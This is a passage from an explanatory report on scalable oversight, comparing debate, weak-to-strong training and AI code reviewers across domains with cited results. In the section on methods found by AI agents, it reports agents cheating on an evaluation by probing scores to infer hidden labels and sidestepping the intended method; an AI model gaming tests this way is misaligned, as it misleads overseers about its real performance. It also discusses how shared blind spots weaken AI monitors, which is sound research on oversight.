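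It is therefore hard to predict from results with AI judges how debate would affect people. In Khan and colleagues' study, human and AI judges both did better with debate than with consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' study, the same debates helped human judges but made some AI judges do worse. The mixed results of the 2024 and 2026 experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate could help people who know less than the models. They could also overestimate it, since a model will trace through a program that a person would only skim.

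Google DeepMind expects AI models to judge most of its training debates, so it makes sense for its experiments to use AI judges. A funder who wants debate to help human reviewers should pay for studies with human reviewers. An obvious next step would be to repeat the code experiment with programmers as judges, which nobody seems to have done.

Using several judges may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion afterwards did not raise it further. Among panels of three copies of the same AI model, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus was not required, outvoted judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different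 models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, though these judges also had different personas, which may have contributed.

### Cooperation instead of debate

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the contest altogether. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. Each model looked for the specific point of disagreement instead of defending its answer, and it could change that answer. The discussion ended when the models agreed or after five turns.

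| What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Picking between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, so debate did not help the judge decide which model to believe. Cooperation did better on average, but mostly because the models settled the question themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so always trusting that model would have worked slightly better than cooperation.

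Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to give correct answers, and if they are, cooperation is a reasonable way to improve those answers. But it is weak oversight, because a judge who almost always accepts a consensus can't protect against two models that share a mistake or a motive to deceive. Cooperation's advantage over debate also reversed slightly with stronger judges.

Any of these methods may become less reliable as the gap in ability between judge and AI system grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) using four games, including debate, planting hidden flaws in code, and Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a secret enemy. They rated the players' ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one in favour of the stronger player.

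Elasky and colleagues report that when each model oversees a slightly stronger one, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap in ability. In every game, though, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. The Mafia results were more encouraging, because players' skill at detection improved faster with general ability than their skill at deception did. But the researchers tested only one setup, with five villagers and one enemy, and the result may not hold for other setups, let alone for oversight of real work.

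### Results by domain

| Study | Domain | What the judge sees | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Short stories, human debaters and judges | Quotations only | Consultancy | +10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Short stories, human judges | Quotations only | Consultancy | +10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Short stories, AI judges | Quotations only | Consultancy | +22 points |
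| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Maths, logic, science and general knowledge | Everything the debaters see | Judge alone | Small gain or none with moderately weaker judges |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and logic puzzles | Problem and full answer | Open consultancy | +7 to +16 points of macro-F1 in three pairings, none in two |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Competition-style maths, during training | Problem, solution and critique | Training without a critic | +2 points of peak accuracy and a more reliable judge |
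| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims, human judges | Claim and arguments | Accuracy before the debate | +7 points |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology, human judges | Two statements and arguments | Accuracy before the debate | +16 points |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology, AI judges without assigned beliefs | Two statements and arguments | Accuracy before the debate | From +6 to −25 points |
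| Jiang and colleagues | Expert-level questions | Question and arguments | Two independent arguments | −8 points |

None of these experiments covers a change to a large working program, a summary of a drug trial, a legal contract, a research proposal, creative writing or the record of an AI agent's work over several days. People are most likely to need help with these kinds of work, which rarely come with an answer key. Elasky and colleagues suggest moving next to work that experts can grade against a list of criteria. When they graded mathematics problems only on the final answer, they found that a critic could approve a correct number without noticing that a crucial step was unjustified.

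Most of the experiments also asked the judge to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, or to accept or reject a single answer. But a judge might instead face two wrong answers, such as two AI-written summaries of a drug trial that are flawed in different ways. *Empirical Progress on Debate* identifies this choice as a neglected problem, because a developer who rewards the better answer still has to make sure that training moves the model towards the truth.

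## Does weak-to-strong training survive a change of domain?

Weak-to-strong training, like debate, uses the same procedure whatever the subject, and its results are about as uneven as debate's. Strong models usually outperform the weaker models that supervise them, but the gain varies greatly by task. The method is least reliable when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar material.

"A change of domain" can mean several things. Suppose a company has trained a strong model on an approver's verdicts about payment software and now wants to check medical software. It could repeat the procedure with an approver who knows medical software, ask the payment approver to label medical software, or use the existing model without collecting new labels. Researchers have tested a version of each, with different results.

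### The procedure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. This was the OpenAI study behind the company's 2024 grants for such work. For each task they took four steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label a new set of examples, mistakes included.
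3. Train a strong model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the strong model could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a student at 72% has recovered 0.6 of the gap. A student at 55% has a recovery of −0.25, and the company would have done better to use the supervisor.

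A student can outperform its supervisor because it already knows a lot from its initial training on text, so the labels mainly have to indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. But the student can also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues found that this happened as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points, though finding that moment requires correct answers.

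Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiment may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. GPT-4 was also probably trained on human answers to similar questions, but there would be no text showing a future model how to do superhuman work.

### One recipe, three results

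The original study showed that a general recipe can have very different results in different domains. It covered 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, as well as chess puzzles and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. In this last task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered with the basic procedure | Most helpful change |
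|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never more than 20% | First training the student on the conversations without their ratings |

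The confidence reward raised median recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. But no change to the training method helped in every domain. The chain of models that worked for chess improved results only slightly on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

With a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less of it on chess. Developers want to use the method on students far stronger than any they can test today, but a trend measured in one domain might reverse in another.

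Weak-to-strong training had its worst results on reward modelling, the task closest to how a lab would use the technique. Burns and colleagues listed the reason as an open question and described their methods as proofs of concept rather than something to deploy.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the 2023 experiments, each supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested what happens when a supervisor labels a different kind of data, as when the payment approver has to label medical software. They compare such a supervisor to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

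In one experiment, researchers trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and trained a stronger model on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the stronger model ended up less accurate than its supervisor. When the supervisor labeled ordinary photographs instead, the same pair of models recovered about 61% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the stronger model reaches when trained on correct labels.

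Jeon and colleagues then tested more natural changes. The table gives accuracy, except in the last row, which shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers. RAVEN is their proposed remedy.

| Task and change | Weak supervisor | Basic student | RAVEN student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
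| Satellite images, new time period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Product reviews, new reviewers (Llama models) | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Medical exams, from India to the US (70B student) | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| Chatbot answers, from helpfulness to harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, basic weak-to-strong training "fails under distribution shifts", which is fair for images but too strong for text. In every text experiment, the basic student did at least slightly better than its supervisor, though it recovered less of the gap than on familiar data. On product reviews, recovery fell from 31% to 11% with one pair of models and from 53% to 30% with another, even though the runs with unfamiliar reviewers had more training examples.

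RAVEN uses several weak supervisors, usually three, and learns how much weight to give each one's labels. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, with each supervisor counting equally. Without this phase, an untrained student could favour whichever supervisor happened to match its initial predictions. The student then trains on all the examples, and RAVEN alternates between updating the student and the weight on each supervisor's labels. In most runs the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although RAVEN never used the correct answers to set the weights.

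Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN recovered more of the gap than the best alternative, with relative increases of 55% for images, 57% for text classification and 33% for chatbot answers. The average gain in accuracy or win rate was only one to two percentage points. On the three image tasks, RAVEN recovered just 16% of the gap.

A company could weight human reviewers in the same way, since some will adapt to a new field better than others. But weighting can't help much if none of the reviewers understands the material. On the medical exams, the supervisor was right about a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing if each question has four options. RAVEN barely improved on the basic student on those exams.

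Other researchers select individual labels instead of supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a component that estimates which weak labels are correct from a model's internal activity. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows an answer. The classifier was trained on one set of science questions but still worked to some extent on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. This is encouraging because a filter that needed new correct labels in every field would defeat much of the purpose of weak-to-strong training.

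### Taking a trained student elsewhere

The company's cheapest option is to use its existing model on medical software without collecting new labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*.

The researchers used three datasets about which chatbot answer is more helpful (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about which is less harmful (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained the supervisor and student on one dataset, then tested them on the other two in the same group without further training. They did this with a pair of Llama models (1B supervising 8B) and a pair of Qwen models (1.7B supervising 8B), for 24 transfers in all.

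Datasets in the same group differ in more than their questions. HelpSteer3 has much longer prompts than Anthropic Helpful. Its labels come from people who graded answers on a scale, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4.

The table shows the Llama models after training on HelpSteer3. Guessing would score 50%. ANCHOR is the remedy that Le and colleagues propose.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
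|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Basic student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| ANCHOR student | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Strong model, correct labels from the test dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The basic student judges helpfulness decently on HelpSteer3 but barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful, so a developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would overestimate its ability.

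The change of dataset contributes more to the shortfall than weak supervision does. The strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also did badly on Anthropic Helpful. Across all 24 transfers, basic students scored 6.4 points lower than strong models trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Replacing the weak labels with correct ones from the original dataset reduced that gap by less than a fifth, to 5.2 points.

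The basic student beat its supervisor in 22 of the 24 transfers to new datasets, tied in one, and was 0.04 points behind in the other. Its average lead, calculated from the accuracies that Le and colleagues report, was 2.4 points on new datasets and 1.2 points on the original ones. That lead closed about 68% of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset when both were tested on new datasets, and 54% on the original ones.

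These calculations use averages because recovery on individual datasets is erratic when the supervisor and ceiling scores are close. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the basic student 88.79%, so the student's gain of less than one point over the supervisor counts as a recovery of about 1,000%.

I think this makes the paper's results more favourable to weak-to-strong training than its title suggests, though they give less support to training an overseer once and using it everywhere. The loss from changing fields is a reason to collect some data in every field where a general protocol or a domain-specific tool will be used. It isn't a reason to prefer domain-specific tools, because a specialised critic trained on correct labels could well suffer the same loss in a new field.

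ANCHOR is designed to preserve the knowledge the strong model had before it learned from the supervisor. During training, it penalises the student if its internal activity drifts too far from that of a frozen copy of the original model. This takes about 14% more training time and no extra time in use. On new datasets, ANCHOR improved on the basic student by about 0.9 points on average, though by much more in the case shown in the table. It failed on one transfer, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with the Qwen models, where the student scored 56.8% and its supervisor 59.4%. The strong Qwen model trained on correct labels also scored below the supervisor on that transfer.

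All of these transfers were between datasets of chatbot answers that measured roughly the same quality. Moving from payment software to medical software would be a larger change, and moving from software to drug trials larger still, so the losses would probably be greater.

### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

How much a student gains also depends on how its supervisor's mistakes compare with its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this for multiple-choice questions:

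(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 points above 82%, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

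Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of supervisor and student models on 15 language tasks. The more similar the two models were at the start, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the smaller gains, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

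Their results also suggest that the supervisor does more than bring out what the student already knows. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model (the strong model trained on correct labels) got wrong, students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% correctly. They had apparently learned something from the supervisor that the strong model had not learned from correct labels. The usual ceiling may therefore be too low. Students started at 75.1% on average and reached 82.5% with weak labels. The ceiling model reached 86.3%, and combining its knowledge with the supervisor's would have given 89.2%.

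This is an argument for using supervisors with specialist knowledge, even if those supervisors are weak. A small model trained on a hospital's records might teach a much stronger general model something that another general model couldn't. Researchers have also begun to turn the general protocol into tools for single fields. For example, *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful examples from unreliably labeled data to train a model that checks the steps of biological reasoning.

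Goel and colleagues compared 130 general models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, one model will gain less from being trained by another. The trend would also affect debate and other methods with AI judges, because judges in the study gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

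### Methods that AI agents found

Better procedures might still make weak-to-strong training work in more fields. In a 2026 project at Anthropic, Wen and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for such procedures. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, and the researchers also tested whether the results carried over.

The agents had worked on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, with a 0.5B-parameter model supervising a 4B one. The researchers applied the two best methods to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct and whether programs were correct. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. A weak supervisor provided new labels for each task, so the experiment tested the training method rather than an already trained student.

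Anthropic's project summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code. The code figure was about twice what methods tuned by people had achieved. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, and that the strong model was much weaker on code than on maths.

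These scores are probably a better guide than the 97%. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test questions effectively became practice questions. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing the answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose to work out the correct label.

Some of the cheating would have been hard to detect by testing on new data. On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The same trick worked on the separate test set of harder problems. On code, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked. Code reviewers should run programs too, but doing so doesn't test whether a student can learn from weak labels. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

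The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which found no clear gain, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's summary describes the method tried there as the agents' most effective, but the full report shows that it had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task, compared with 97% for the best method. The method tried revises the supervisor's labels where it estimates they are likely to be wrong. The reported results don't include a trial of the best method on a production model.

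Anthropic's later experiments with similar agents had better results on larger models, but they addressed a different problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model.

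A weaker model did improve a stronger one here, but public benchmarks measured the progress, so the weaker model didn't have to judge for itself whether the stronger model's answers were right. Weak-to-strong training is meant to address the difficulty of making that judgment.

Using AI agents to improve oversight also brings back the problem of shared mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with the same weights, data and training may make more correlated errors than human researchers would. Optimisation also tends to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agreement among many agents that a method works in a new field would then be much weaker evidence than it looks.

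### From easy questions to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation is a related approach that avoids unreliable labels by training a model only on problems people can label correctly, in the hope that it will also handle harder ones. For example, a company might train a model on small software changes that its approver fully understands, then use it on large ones.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies that disagree about how well training at one difficulty level carries over to another. A 2024 study found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Others found that hard training data was better, or that skill carried over only between questions of similar difficulty.

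Kordi and colleagues used the results of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions in six datasets covering subjects such as science, maths and reasoning. They divided each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. When the test questions were much harder or much easier than the training questions, models sometimes did worse than with no training.

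This is a problem for the bet, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. The researchers also found that questions that are hard for models are often not hard for people. Oversight depends on difficulty for people, because the easy set consists of whatever people can label. Some of those questions might be hard for the model, so training on them could cover more of the range of difficulty for the model than "easy" suggests. The 2024 study with the hopeful result used human measures of difficulty as well as a model-based one.

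Real tasks may also have complications that the test sets lack. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that easy-to-hard methods can end up predicting some prominent feature of the text instead of its truth, and that they are often overconfident about questions of value, which may have no correct answer. Combining several predictors reduced the first problem without solving it. Earlier tests had mostly used datasets without these complications, so their results may have been too optimistic. In real use, a developer would have no correct labels to compare against and might never find out that the method had failed.

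## How well do code reviewers work, and do they help outside code?

Code reviewers work well enough for software companies to use them every day. In a 2026 test, the best one found about 72% of known bugs in open-source projects. There is much less evidence that a reviewer trained on code helps people check other kinds of work, and the most direct test dates from 2024. OpenAI's research is useful for examining both questions because the company has described its progress from first experiment to product.

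### Training a critic on planted bugs

To train CriticGPT in 2024, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to put bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They could run an existing critic on the altered program, and the researchers asked them to use bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

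The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or included made-up or trivial ones. OpenAI used the overall ratings to train a GPT-4-class critic with RLHF.

Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary answer was better. Planting bugs in programs increased agreement because the contractors then knew what was wrong. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

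Contractors compared critiques by CriticGPT and by people on planted bugs and on real mistakes that an earlier rater had caught. On the real mistakes, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 62.8% of the time. When a person edited a draft by CriticGPT, contractors preferred the result to an unaided person's critique 60.4% of the time. On planted bugs, they preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time. The people writing critiques spent a median of about 50 minutes on each one, but they made fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

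Larger models caught more planted bugs even without special training. Extrapolating from that trend, McAleese and colleagues estimated that OpenAI would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT through scale alone. This estimate covers only planted bugs, and CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on real mistakes because it had learned not to report the kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

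CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked that the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir2" would have passed. CriticGPT caught this security hole, but the same critique also faulted the program for being unable to write to files, which nobody had asked it to do.

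People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected the critic had too little computing power, since they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique of each. The purpose of the project was to train models to write better code, but the researchers never tested whether training on critic-assisted ratings would do this, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

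### CriticGPT outside code

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly to non-coding tasks, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of answers that had been marked as flawless by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

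The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, whereas the second raters' answers were not selected this way. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding mistakes. Suppose 1,000 answers are marked as flawless. Second raters would mark down about 60. If the critic flagged 250 answers and reviewers confirmed 24% of those, they would also find 60 bad answers. The critic would have saved them from reading the other 750, but it would not have found more mistakes. If it flagged 800, reviewers would confirm 192. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share the critic flagged.

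Reading the critique could also have changed the reviewers' verdicts, either by alerting them to a mistake they would have missed or by convincing them that a good answer was bad. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of reviewers, one with critiques and one without, and have experts judge which verdicts were correct.

Even a fair comparison of this kind wouldn't show that training on code was responsible. The researchers give no result for ordinary ChatGPT as a critic of the same answers, and no separate figure for tasks without code. The 24% shows that CriticGPT could direct reviewers to answers worth a second look, but it is weak evidence that skill at finding bugs carried over to essays or medical advice.

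Newer experiments also find some transfer, but they measure something further from human oversight. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, this model beat earlier ones by 3.3 points on code and by an average of 2.7 points on general and reasoning tasks. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that adding critique training on code to ordinary training raised scores on four logical reasoning tasks by an average of 4 points. Those scores measure the model's own answers, so they don't show that it became better at criticising other answers.

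Training a code critic in one programming language has produced only a small measured gain in others, even though transfer between programming languages should be easier than transfer to medicine or law. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a critic trained only on Python work that advised coding agents on 300 tasks in nine other languages. With its advice, the agents solved six more tasks, a gain of 2 percentage points.

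### From experiment to product

CriticGPT reviewed short programs that fit in a single answer, but a change to a real product can break code in a file that the programmer never opened. For example, a new line in payment software might retry a charge after a dropped connection when a function elsewhere already does the same. A reviewer that sees only the new line can't detect that the customer will pay twice.

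The Codex reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, it follows the connections between parts of the program and runs tests to check its conclusions. Trębacz and colleagues compared several versions on recent changes to open-source projects, with experienced engineers grading the comments. GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. With repository access and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

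OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision, so its code reviewer misses some real bugs but raises fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will stop using a noisy safeguard. Over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. When it commented on a change inside OpenAI, the author altered the code 52.7% of the time.

### When is a comment worth reading?

Trębacz and colleagues express the tradeoff as a formula for the expected value of a comment:

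P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later repairs, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, it saves an average of 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) minutes, or 70*p* − 15. The reviewer should post the comment if *p* is above 15/70, or about 21%. At 50%, the programmer saves an average of 20 minutes.

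The table shows how the break-even point moves under other invented costs.

| Comment | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to check | Extra minutes lost if false | Break-even chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Serious bug | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Small style problem | 6 | 5 | 10 | 94% |
| Ordinary bug that is slow to check | 60 | 40 | 10 | 71% |

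How useful reviewers are outside code depends a lot on how much work it takes to check their comments. A programmer can often check a reported bug by running one test, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug summary is misleading may have to read much of the trial report. A reviewer for such summaries would therefore have to be right far more often to be worth using. Checking can be slow in software too. In her talk, Trębacz described several occasions when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found that it was right only after investigating for an hour.

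*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts how the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reported security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Using the figures in the table's first row, someone who reads a report with a 5% chance of being right would lose more than 11 minutes on average.

The formula leaves out the bugs that a reviewer never mentions. A reviewer that posts one excellent comment a month would have a high value per comment while missing nearly every bug. A company therefore also has to measure recall, the share of bugs the reviewer catches, especially if programmers take silence as approval.

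### Different checkers for training and for users

OpenAI also uses automated checks while training its models to write code, but it keeps them separate from the reviewer it gives to programmers. Nobody has to read the checker's output during training, so checking takes almost no human time. If a false alarm wastes the equivalent of one minute and a correct warning still saves 60, reporting a possible problem is worthwhile when the chance that it is real exceeds about 1.6%. It therefore makes sense for the training checker to report nearly every possible problem.

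The training checker can also use information that the shipped reviewer doesn't have. For a training task, OpenAI can tell the checker exactly what the program is supposed to do. A reviewer of real changes often has to infer this from incomplete descriptions. If a programmer removes a spending limit from payment software, the reviewer has to work out whether the removal was intentional or a mistake.

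Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker to review code and to train models. A model trained with an oversensitive checker might write overly cautious or stylised code, which would annoy programmers and make later review harder. A false alarm that does little harm once can do much more when repeated thousands of times in training, because the model learns to avoid whatever triggers it. In Google DeepMind's maths experiments, a fixed critic was also a poor source of rewards, so a lab can't assume that a checker that succeeds as a product will provide a good training signal.

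### When the reviewer checks its own model's code

Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote alone. Authors altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. In a separate test on known problems in OpenAI's own code, the reviewer found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code. Its recall on Codex-written code also fell more sharply when it had less computing power.

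Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the comment rates that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, and that oversight is not meaningfully weaker. The rates can't really support that conclusion, because if the writer and reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer will make no comment and neither percentage will reflect the missed problem. The recall test is more relevant, but it used only problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and a person had confirmed, so it would also miss a blind spot common to OpenAI's models.

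The gap could have an innocent explanation. Programmers may pay less attention to comments on code they didn't write, or the bugs left in Codex's work may be harder to find. Having a model from another AI developer review the same changes would help separate these possibilities, although accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

### What outside tests found in 2026

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI could write and review software with almost no human supervision. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, collected 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. In half the cases, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was accepted. In the other half, people found it only afterwards. The AI reviewers weren't told there was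 a bug. They ranked their findings by severity, and the table shows how often their top five findings included the known bug.

| Model | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The best result rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between models released in February and July 2026. A review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. The middle column of results is the most encouraging for oversight, because a reviewer found nearly two-thirds of a set of bugs that people had missed.

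Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Both figures follow from how they built the test. People caught the first half of the bugs by definition, and the agent caught 64.2% of the second half, which brings the total to 82.1%. Nobody measured how well people review code while reading an agent's comments.

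The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug.

A code reviewer can lose much of its benefit even when it moves only from one set of codebases to another. Performance fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on 800 changes from two large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs in these repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and more required knowledge of the wider project. The difference in visibility accounted for about a fifth of the drop. The models had not seen the private code in training, which may explain some of the rest.

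Better instructions helped more than extra reviewers. Encouraging a model to explore the code more thoroughly raised performance by 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents raised it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. This fits the finding from debate experiments that a single critique gives most of the benefit.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. The best systems found about a third of 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects. They used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and their instructions were to review the changed lines without running the code. The bugs also differ, so the gap between one-third and 72% doesn't measure how much repository access helps.

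In their results, AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A company that measures success by the usefulness of comments could overlook this weakness. The positive reactions to OpenAI's reviewer and its 52.7% action rate are evidence that its comments are worth reading, but they don't measure how many bugs it misses.

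### Do people review better with help?

Developers act on many AI review comments, but the share depends heavily on what researchers count. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 278,790 review conversations on 300 projects up to November 2025 and checked whether suggested code ended up in the project.

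| Study | Who made the comment | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex, inside OpenAI | The author altered the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex, on public projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% |
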